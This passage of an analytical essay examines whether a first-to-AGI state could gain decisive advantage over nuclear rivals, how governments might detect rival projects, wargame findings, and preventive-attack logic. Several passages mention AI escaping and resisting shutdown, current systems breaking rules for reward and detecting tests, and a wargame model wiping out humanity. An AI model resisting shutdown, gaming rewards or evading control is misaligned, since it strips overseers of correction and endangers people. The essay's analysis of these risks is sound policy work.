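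**A near-perfect defence** looks even harder to Fearon. Attackers can use missiles that change course unpredictably, surround them with decoys and program them before launch so that there are no later signals to hijack. Even if a missile shield worked, a rival could hide weapons on the seabed, send underwater drones into ports or smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities. Fearon asks why a state that can't keep out drugs should expect to keep out every small nuclear weapon. Russia's worries about American missile defences appear to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

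He concedes that an AI capable of widespread mind control could defeat all of this, but he thinks nuclear weapons would then be far from the worst problem. More generally, he objects to a debate in which people can answer every countermeasure by assuming the AI has another power.

Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Winter-Levy reach a similar conclusion in their 80,000 Hours interview. Submarines are hard to find because radar barely penetrates seawater, the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Lalwani also asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. But both make an exception for very fast AI progress, which might leave a rival no time to respond.

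### The strongest answers to Fearon

Many of Fearon's countermeasures would take years. The first Columbia-class submarine is scheduled to take eleven years to build, from 2020 to 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) concludes that a state might be unable to stay ahead of an adversary whose science was speeding up. Decoys and paper codes would be quicker, but a state has to know which weakness it is fixing. The Cold War offers a partial precedent. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s, but the United States never tried to use those periods for a disarming strike. This suggests that a temporary advantage at sea is hard to use.

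Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most direct case against Fearon. He lists six things an attacker must do:

- prevent the victim from launching as soon as it detects the attack
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its missile silos
- intercept any missiles that survive
- overcome the moral taboo on using nuclear weapons

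Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has ruled this out. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Very accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo.

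His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender loses. The defender would win if AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, but that would be a hundredfold fall. The tenfold fall he forecasts would make the interceptor cost $1 million, the same as the missile. A much richer state could still win when the costs are equal.

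Even a tenfold fall in costs is a lot to expect. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration takes 21% to 22%. If AI made both free, costs would fall to between about a third and a half of their present level. The rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale expects some savings there, because much of the price of components pays for design and testing. Interceptors in orbit also wouldn't stop a bomb that arrived by ship.

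Fearon concedes that AI might disable a rival's command and communications for a while, but argues that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before those systems recovered. That is right, but the paralysis would give the attacker more time than the few minutes it would otherwise have to hit every target. States that feared paralysis might automate their response. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think such systems might appeal to states that were falling behind.

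Fearon also concedes that AI could bring real gains below the nuclear threshold. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and the first state to use AI well might seize other territory that nuclear powers wouldn't risk their cities to defend. China could use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A state that could fix its own security holes and shut down an enemy's communications could gain a large, if brief, conventional advantage. On balance, Fearon expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. But Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and a Chinese lead in AI could decide whether China takes the island, even if the United States and China could still destroy each other.

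Believing that a first strike would work could be dangerous even if the strike would fail. Karl Mueller argues in Perry World House's collection that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how states that doubted their weapons would survive might move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he accepts that fear on both sides could make a crisis more dangerous. Such fears make the run-up riskier without making the winner dominant, and they could tempt a rival to attack the leading state before it reaches superintelligence.

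The hardest objection to answer is that a superintelligence might invent weapons nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues say that people speculating about how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear state could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, which is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain. But the leading state's officials might not understand such a weapon either. Their government would have to stake its cities on an untested weapon, relying on assurances from the AI that invented it.

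Fearon's argument is the stronger one if the lead is a few months, or if progress is slow enough for rivals to respond. It is weaker if the lead is several years and progress is very rapid. Even then, as Delaney notes, a state could be almost sure of defeating a rival and still suffer heavy losses, for example if a few of the rival's surviving warheads reached its cities.

### Other ways AGI could change national power

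Dominance over a rival is only one possible consequence. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, listed five national security problems that AGI might create, and Mitre presented them to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. Fearon's chapter responds to their list.

| Problem | Example | Fearon's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A cyberattack that also disables the victim's ability to hit back in kind | Too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attack |
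| Systemic shifts in power | AGI changes the contest between forces that hide and forces that seek them | Too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attack |
| Nonexperts with dangerous weapons | AGI coaches an amateur through building destructive malware | Deserves more attention |
| Artificial entities | A misaligned system escapes and resists being switched off | No considered view |
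| Instability | States misjudge a rival's progress and arm or strike in response | Deserves somewhat more attention |

Mitre thinks that, in the history of military innovation, states that adopted a technology well have generally done better than those that discovered it. A state could therefore be first to AGI and still lose ground in the systemic shift that followed. Being first would also do little to protect it from amateurs with dangerous weapons, who might be using a copy of its own system.

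Stokes's report for CNAS identifies five ways AGI could alter the balance between the United States and China: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and AGI's political effects. Stokes argues that any gain in power still depends on whether AGI can do useful work at a competitive cost.

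If AGI could do an engineer's job but needed so many chips that it cost twice the engineer's salary, its owner would have little economic reason to use it. Chips would also limit how many copies a state could run, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to become a measure of economic power. A state with the best system could still produce less than a rival running a slightly worse one on far more chips.

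Influence over information could let a government shape opinion abroad as well as at home. Fearon doubts that AI-written propaganda would persuade huge majorities to adopt one view. He thinks it more likely to deepen distrust and division, as social media already have. That could still help a state that wanted to weaken its rivals, but it wouldn't give the state much control over what people did next. Its own citizens would also be exposed to the same methods.

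The limits of production, adoption and nuclear deterrence already described apply to new military capabilities. The political effects are harder to predict. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's impact on society, because a country that grew richer while its people lost their jobs and their trust in government might become weaker. He also advises Washington not to constrain other countries' choices unnecessarily. A leading state that used AGI to bully its partners might lose some of them.

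An authoritarian government might gain the most at home. Aschenbrenner describes robotic police that never disobey and AI systems that use nearly perfect lie detection to assess every citizen for dissent. Such a government could make itself far safer from coups and revolts even if it never gained any ground against a nuclear-armed rival. Deterrence between states wouldn't protect citizens from this kind of control.

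### If the winner loses control

Unlike Stokes's other mechanisms, loss of control could cancel all the gains of being first. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. As CNAS (2026) explained in March, engineers therefore can't simply read a large system's code to find out how it will act, and the deception and rapid change of war make its behaviour even harder to predict. A misaligned system might be running its owner's weapons before anyone noticed the misalignment, as Sarvia's generals discovered.

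Hendrycks and colleagues think the danger is greatest during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems design their successors without people. Such a recursion is also the quickest route to a large lead, but they argue that a state running one at full speed with present safeguards would probably lose control. Rendall and colleagues stress that misalignment remains uncertain, but they cite evidence that current systems sometimes knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward and can often tell when they are being tested. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

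If the decisive-advantage argument is right, this risk is worse for the leader. A system that could defeat another superpower's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's as well. A smaller failure, such as an AI disabling part of its owner's power grid, might only give a rival the lead, but a complete failure would leave both countries facing the same threat. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could place itself at the top of an international hierarchy, but that a superintelligence outside human control might take that place instead.

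Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind. They compare this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, put the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, which is about 33,000 times lower than 10%.

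## How would a government find out, and how would it decide?

Officials should want to know how close a rival is to superintelligence before they accept a real risk of losing control of an AI to stay ahead. They would struggle to find out, because foreign governments can observe many of the inputs to a large AI project but few of its results. Leaders would probably have to act on evidence that fits several explanations.

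### Why there would be no test to detect

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in secret in August 1949. Within days an American weather plane over the North Pacific collected radioactive dust from the explosion, which left little doubt that the Soviet Union had a working bomb. President Truman told the public in late September.

A laboratory can finish training a superintelligent system without any outward sign. The system is a file of numbers on chips the laboratory may have owned for years, and its makers can use it for their own research without telling anyone. The political scientist Sarah Kreps points out in Perry World House's 2025 collection that AI progress cannot be counted the way missiles can. Most of it lies in datasets, private code and computer clusters, and a state can hide its code or disclose only part of it.

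An announcement wouldn't be conclusive either. A company that wants investors or subsidies has a reason to say it has built AGI, and a government planning a surprise has a reason to deny it. Outsiders could ask to test the system, but they would learn only how it performed on the tasks they thought to set, and its owner could give them a weaker version.

There is also no agreed threshold to watch for. Kreps thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. They expect different rates of progress and also define AGI differently. Kreps requires a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields, while Brundage's forecast leaves out robotics. Analysts using the two definitions could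 therefore report a breakthrough years apart.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together members of Congress and security experts, who broadly agreed that the risks grow as systems become more capable and don't depend on a single milestone. Stokes's report for CNAS accordingly recommends that Washington track several performance thresholds, along with the inputs to AGI.

### What intelligence services could watch

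Computing hardware is the easiest input to follow. Brundage notes that a few companies, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, produce most of the world's advanced AI compute or the machines needed to make it. Large clusters also take a lot of construction and electricity. Governments can therefore roughly estimate how much compute a rival has, but every sign they might use can be hidden or has an innocent explanation.

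| Sign | What it might reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | How large a system the rival could train | Sales records miss smuggled chips, and many buyers only want to serve ordinary customers |
| Electricity use | Whether a cluster is running, and how hard | A popular chatbot can use as much power as a training run |
| Data centres | Where a large project might be | The operator may be working for someone else, or the real work may be abroad |
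| Staff movements | Whether leading researchers have joined a secret project | Researchers also move for better pay |
| Unexplained results | Whether someone has a tool that others lack | A stolen model or a very good human team could produce the same results |

Brundage cites a 2025 news report about Chinese AI companies that flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American chip controls. Anyone counting the chips inside China would have missed that work. He also doubts that outward signs alone could show whether a cluster serves civilian or military purposes. China's AI Plus programme would require many of the same data centres as a secret push for superintelligence, and a state with a much better training method might not need to build anything unusual.

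When a rival's researchers stop publishing, it can be a sign of a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but the same inference would be riskier today because AI companies often stop publishing to protect trade secrets.

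Unexplained results are hard to interpret because the cause could be a rival, a criminal group or an AI that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, that began with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A government that had already retaliated against China would have attacked the wrong party and lost a possible partner against the AI.

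Several weak signs of a secret project don't necessarily add up to strong evidence. Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a rival is running a secret superintelligence project. They then see a surge in chip purchases, which they would expect 90% of the time if the project existed and 20% of the time if it didn't. The probability rises only to about 19%. A second sign of the same quality would raise it to 52%, and a third to 83%, but only if the signs were independent. Chip purchases, electricity use and data centre construction aren't independent, because a country that builds data centres for its factories also needs chips and electricity. Analysts who see all three signs could learn little more than they would from one.

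A spy inside the laboratory would help more. Brundage wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were far from able to stop sophisticated state hackers, so Beijing may know more about American progress than Washington knows about China's. Even a good spy might not learn everything that matters. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, identifies three main uncertainties about future AI: how capable it becomes, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. A spy could copy test results that bear on capability, but the laboratory's own engineers might not know how well they could control the system, just as Norland's didn't in the invented case.

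Inferences from a rival's chips and buildings alone would be weak grounds for war. Stolen test results would be better evidence, but a government would still have to rule out that the rival had planted them. These doubts strengthen the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### Is uncertainty or speed the greater danger?

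Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. She draws on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten others because they can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The others assume the worst, arm themselves, and may decide that attacking early is safer than waiting. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer AGI remains half-built and hard to observe, she argues, the more chances states have to misjudge each other. Moving to AGI quickly and fairly openly could therefore be safer than moving slowly.

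Kreps also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to estimate how an opponent would react to a blockade, or how sanctions might harm the country imposing them. Rivals could build separate systems but agree on some common assumptions, so that they at least expected similar consequences from the same move. This is the less convincing part of her case. She accepts that governments could rely too heavily on such forecasts, and that errors could make misunderstandings worse. A government would also have to believe a forecast that favoured backing down.

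Brundage sees speed itself as the danger. He argues that competition already leads companies to take shortcuts, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Around 2023, companies sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers often had between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of the change, but says companies still released models with flaws they knew about or could easily have found.

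He worries about a "flash war" between states, which he compares to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. One side's automated defences might respond to a false alarm, the other side's systems might respond to that, and the fighting could spread before anyone could call the other side. The nuclear powers had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence and to set up hotlines, but with AI the balance of power might shift within weeks.

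Kreps's proposal depends on governments tracking each other's progress through published tests and rough compute figures. She concedes that a state that opened up while its rival kept secrets could be at a disadvantage, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. A race would worsen this problem because both sides would have more to hide.

Faster progress also makes old intelligence about a rival less useful. If a government's information about the rival's best system is three months old, then at the pace METR measured, the rival's best system may now handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. If task length doubled every month, the tasks could be eight times as long. Kreps is persuasive about the dangers of uncertainty, but more openness would reduce them more than faster progress would.

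### Two Moonshots

Several groups have used games to study how officials might decide under this kind of uncertainty. RAND's Day After AGI exercises are the most relevant. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours. In each run, ten to sixteen people meet for two hours and don't need to prepare. They typically play the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

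*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks the government for direct support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI.

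The players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company was right about its system. China's $200 billion budget was little help, because it could pay for ordinary expansion. In 2025, TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reported that five American companies were together putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres.

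Players often recommended investing more in American AI and loosening energy regulations. They also looked for ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed more about China, and their views depended largely on two beliefs.

The first was about whether AGI would give its first owner a first-mover advantage. Players who believed this wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. The belief also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. The second was about safety. Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to hinder China or speed up American work. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

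Even the time the players thought they had depended on what they meant by AGI. An adviser who expects AGI to design its own successors may think a week is too long to wait, while one who imagines a very capable office worker can wait for another month of tests.

The scenario was the same in all six runs, so much of the disagreement probably came from beliefs that players already held. A real president's advisers might disagree for the same reason, and better intelligence about China's chips wouldn't resolve a dispute over what AGI would do for the country that has it. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a lead in AGI would last. But Fearon and Pimpale disagree about whether such a lead could overcome nuclear deterrence, even without the time pressure of a crisis.

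### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a longer game that follows a race over several simulated years. Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. In each turn they choose two policy actions and decide how to divide their research effort, and they can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then works out the results, often with dice. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

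No team in the games chose to delay deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice almost every time. Many players had backgrounds in AI safety, and players in company roles often lectured governments about its importance.

In these games, government players tended to respond to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation while companies were automating large parts of the workforce. American teams spent many turns on elections, and a new president often abandoned the previous strategy. Spying was widespread, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. But the race often had no single winner, because more than one team reached the most advanced level of AI in the final turn.

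TIME described a game in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator said made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. No team spent anything on safety research in the turn when human-level AI came within reach. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

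### What the games can and cannot show

Such exercises are a good way to find gaps in a government's preparations. RAND's players kept asking for a fast way to check technical claims, and none existed. When experienced people keep asking for something that doesn't exist, a government should probably build it before a crisis. Smith and colleagues argue that games suit problems where nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related.

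Such games are much less useful for estimating probabilities. The 43 Intelligence Rising games were nothing like a random sample of real decisions. If they had been, the absence of any delay would suggest with 95% confidence that leaders would delay less than about 7% of the time. But the same three people designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and many players belonged to social circles already concerned about AI risk. TIME notes that the rules assume powerful AI will arrive soon and is likely to be dangerous. Players also know that the game is about to end and that nobody will really die, which makes a gamble easier. The results do show that people who understand the danger can talk themselves into accepting it.

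The games' portrayals of China call for particular caution. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. But 28 of the 43 games took place in Britain or the United States, and none of the in-person games were in China, so the result may show only how outsiders imagine the Chinese government.

A simulation with a team on each side can reveal misunderstandings that a single group might miss. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the two countries. The American team thought it was showing restraint, but the Chinese team saw its actions as preparations for combat. If teams can misread military signals, which both countries have studied for decades, they could easily misread a sudden pause at an AI laboratory.

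Governments have held exercises too. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a series of meetings in the White House Situation Room to prepare for AGI. Officials from defence, intelligence, energy and other agencies tried to anticipate both countries' moves and played out those moves against each other, but the details remain classified.

In March 2025 the Canadian government and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, convened about 30 officials and experts in Ottawa. Their scenarios included two or more superintelligent systems under human control, a single system under human control, and at least one system that nobody could control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota associate a single controlled system with a risk of global tyranny, whichever country owns it. Canada would therefore need to know what was happening in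 the laboratories of its closest ally, the United States, as well as in China's.

### Who decides when a company owns the system?

In Two Moonshots, the US government learns about a possible American AGI because a company asks for help. A company that needed no help might not tell the government for some time. American laboratories own their models' weights and usually decide when to train a system, use it internally or release it.

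The president could still influence AI companies through contracts, export controls and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Taking over a company would be much harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

Intelligence Rising includes similar obstacles. When American players tried to nationalise a company, facilitators could make them overcome resistance in Congress or a legal challenge. American teams more often formed partnerships in which the government protected the company but the company kept the final say over deployment. A president in that position could have to defend a system and deal with Beijing's reaction to it without controlling its deployment.

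Chinese teams faced less of this problem because the government and the company often acted as one. That fits Remler's point that no Chinese company is politically able to refuse the party. But Chinese officials would still depend on the company's engineers to explain what the system could do.

American officials would depend on engineers as well. Players in Robot Insurgency pointed out that most AI experts work in the private sector, so the government might need the laboratories' help to analyse a dangerous model quickly. In Two Moonshots, the people best able to check the company's claim might work for the company or its competitors, and so have a stake in the answer. CAISI's testers would be more independent, but they would need access to the unreleased system. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted a framework for cooperation between the government and AI companies. It would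 have to specify when a company must report a breakthrough, who may test the system and who can order the company to wait.

Foreign governments would also have to guess whether a company or its government was in charge. Kreps warns that a company's actions could cause an escalation that no government intended. If an American laboratory suddenly bought far more chips and moved its best researchers to a guarded site, Beijing might mistake a business decision for a secret national programme.

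## Would a state attack to stop a rival's project?

A government might consider destroying a guarded site if it believed the site held a rival's superintelligence project. Such an attack between the United States and China looks unlikely, because it could start a nuclear war and might only delay the project. It would become more likely if leaders expected superintelligence to arrive quickly and give its owner a lasting advantage.

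Such an attack would be preventive, intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to a strike that seems imminent. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival could gain a decisive advantage in power.

### Why promises may not prevent a war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments in a dispute can usually find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they might fight anyway, which James Fearon described in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is the commitment problem: a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its later strength. Even if it is sincere today, nobody can hold it to its word once it is strong enough to demand more. A declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. *Uncertainty, information,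 and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that the same logic applies to new technology, since rivals may attack to stop a development that would shift power.

The invented countries Norland and Sarvia both want to control a strait, which is worth 1 to its owner in each of two periods. Norland's laboratory has not yet finished its superintelligent system, and Sarvia would win a war now with probability 0.7. That war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner would hold the strait in both periods. Once Norland has superintelligence, it would win a war with probability 0.95.

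If Sarvia attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole strait, worth 1. In the second period, Norland could expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from a war, so it would reject any settlement that gave it less. That leaves at most 0.15 for Sarvia, so waiting gives it at most 1.15 in total. This is less than 1.3, so Sarvia attacks.

Norland would concede a lot to avoid this, because it expects only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war now. Suppose it offered Sarvia the whole strait today and 0.3 of the strait's value later. Sarvia would do as well as it would by fighting, and Norland would keep 0.7. But Norland could get 0.85 by going to war in the second period, so Sarvia has no reason to believe the offer.

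Sarvia holds back if war is destructive enough. Suppose fighting in either period reduces each side's payoff by 0.5. Attacking now is then worth 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 to Sarvia. A later war would be worth only 0.45 to Norland, so Sarvia could keep up to 0.55 in the second period, and waiting is worth at most 1.55. Even if Norland later took everything, Sarvia would get 1 from accepting the whole strait now, which is more than it would get by attacking. If Sarvia can count on the best available settlement, it no longer prefers to attack once war reduces each side's payoff by more than 0.175.

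Two other changes would restrain Sarvia, even with the cost of war back at 0.1. First, a successful strike might only delay Norland's project. Sarvia would then win the first period but could get no more than 0.15 in the second, so attacking would be worth about 0.7, counting a failed attack as worth nothing before costs. Second, Sarvia might doubt that the project would work. If it failed and Norland grew no stronger, Sarvia could keep up to 0.8 in the second period. Sarvia would then attack only if it thought the project had at least a 77% chance of success, and intelligence about an AI project would rarely justify that much confidence.

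Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that bargaining over shares is a good model of a race for a technology that could shift power suddenly. If superintelligence gave its owner everything, there would be little left to divide, and a settlement would be even harder to reach. But the damage from war still matters. A nuclear war over the strait would harm both countries far more than control of the strait would benefit either. Sarvia might risk one only if it thought Norland's success would threaten its survival.

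### What makes an attack more likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of theory to AGI in its usual sense. They ask what would follow politically if rapid progress continued, without trying to predict whether anyone will build AGI. RAND published their study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and Clark (2025) quotes its four main variables in *Import AI 430*. Each variable corresponds to part of the invented case.

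| RAND's variable | In the invented case | In a real race |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Norland's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.95 | How suddenly AGI changes the balance, and for how long |
| How well an attack would work | Sarvia's 0.7 chance of success | Whether strikes would end the project or only delay it |
| What an attack would cost | 0.1 or 0.5 | Retaliation, possibly nuclear |
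| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Norland will use its full strength later | Whether leaders expect the rival to attack or coerce them once it is stronger |

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive action and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. If armies and industries take years to absorb AGI, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

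The study also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This seems plausible, because the owner of AGI could use it to plan the attack and defend against retaliation. If AGI raised Sarvia's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9, for example, attacking would be worth 1.7 instead of 1.3. The owner would also know what the technology could do, while a government without it would be relying on forecasts. So if China built AGI first, Washington might need to worry about Chinese attacks on American laboratories that were close to catching up. Americans have discussed this risk less than whether the United States should attack China.

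*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an Argentine defence university's repost of a RAND abstract, distinguishes two decisions: what leaders do when they believe a competitor is about to win the race to artificial general intelligence, and how they respond to challengers once their own state has won.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because leaders must understand AGI to prepare for it but may be readier to attack once they are convinced of its power. He thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on how many leaders become convinced. This gives too much weight to one belief, since a president could be certain that AGI would transform warfare and still decide that bombing a nuclear power was worse than letting a rival build AGI first.

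Leaders' estimates of timing may matter as much as their beliefs about power. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state receives unreliable information about a rival's weapons programme. The estimated time until the rival finishes predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. For AI, that estimate could change suddenly. After seeing a stolen test result, a government might conclude that a project it had thought was five years from success would finish in months, leaving little time to check the evidence.

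Rendall and colleagues give reasons why a state might not attack. Policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over activity that looks harmless. But leaders might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were letting a rival gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think this would be especially likely if a rival's leading AIs were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

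### The Soviet, Chinese and Iraqi bomb programmes

Governments have faced a similar decision over nuclear weapons. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had them, and some Americans wanted to keep it that way by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy an untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a public speech that the United States start a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. A few days later, the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

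President Truman rejected preventive war, partly on moral grounds. Some also doubted that it would work. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill up to 2.7 million people without forcing the Soviet Union to surrender. Soviet troops could still have overrun much of Western Europe. American intelligence on when the Soviet Union would have a bomb was also poor. On 20 September 1949 the CIA still estimated that this would most probably happen in mid-1953, although the Soviet Union had tested a bomb three weeks earlier.

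The Chinese programme was an easier target, since China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied air strikes and sabotage. The following year a State Department paper concluded that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers said they would rather let China test a bomb than strike without provocation, and China tested one on 16 October.

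American analysts had expected China to use plutonium and were surprised that the bomb used enriched uranium. A strike based on their expectation might have missed the source of the bomb's fuel. The feared shift in power also proved manageable, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test. Officials can overestimate the effects of a rival's new weapon, although this doesn't show that superintelligence would be as manageable as a small nuclear arsenal.

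On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce material for nuclear weapons. The target was a single large building, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, but Israel suffered no serious military retaliation.

The raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq moved to a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one. A Chinese AI project would also be a much harder target than Iraq's programme was, because it would have many sites, a nuclear arsenal to deter attack, and engineers who could start again elsewhere.

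### Stokes's proposals for action against China

Jacob Stokes's CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* reopened this debate in August 2026. Press accounts mixed what he wrote with what he said at an online event a week later. The summary on CNAS's website includes his call to rehearse intervention against a Chinese AGI project but doesn't mention military strikes, and some readers online accused journalists of inventing that detail.

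*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage from the full report on how a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI systems by sending in agents or hacking them. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*, quotes Stokes's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. The South China Morning Post, whose story other outlets drew on, reported that he wanted the government to consider strikes on data centres in extreme circumstances, possibly before China had AGI.

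| What Stokes proposed or argued | Where |
|---|---|
| Rehearse when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project | Summary, 27 August |
| A state that is behind could use infiltration or cyberattack | Full report |
| Consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, the option most likely to cause a war | Full report |
| Military and intelligence agencies should start working out what evidence would justify such action | Online event, 3 September |
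| Policymakers should learn the technology's details, as they once did with nuclear weapons | Online event, 3 September |

Wilkins puts the spoken remark about nuclear weapons directly after a sentence about bombing, so Stokes appears to have written both. The Chinese news site 观察者网 correctly reports that the call for an intelligence assessment was made at the event, but its commentary presents Stokes's discussion of preventive strikes as a threat to carry them out. Stokes wants the government to plan for an attack but doesn't recommend launching one now.

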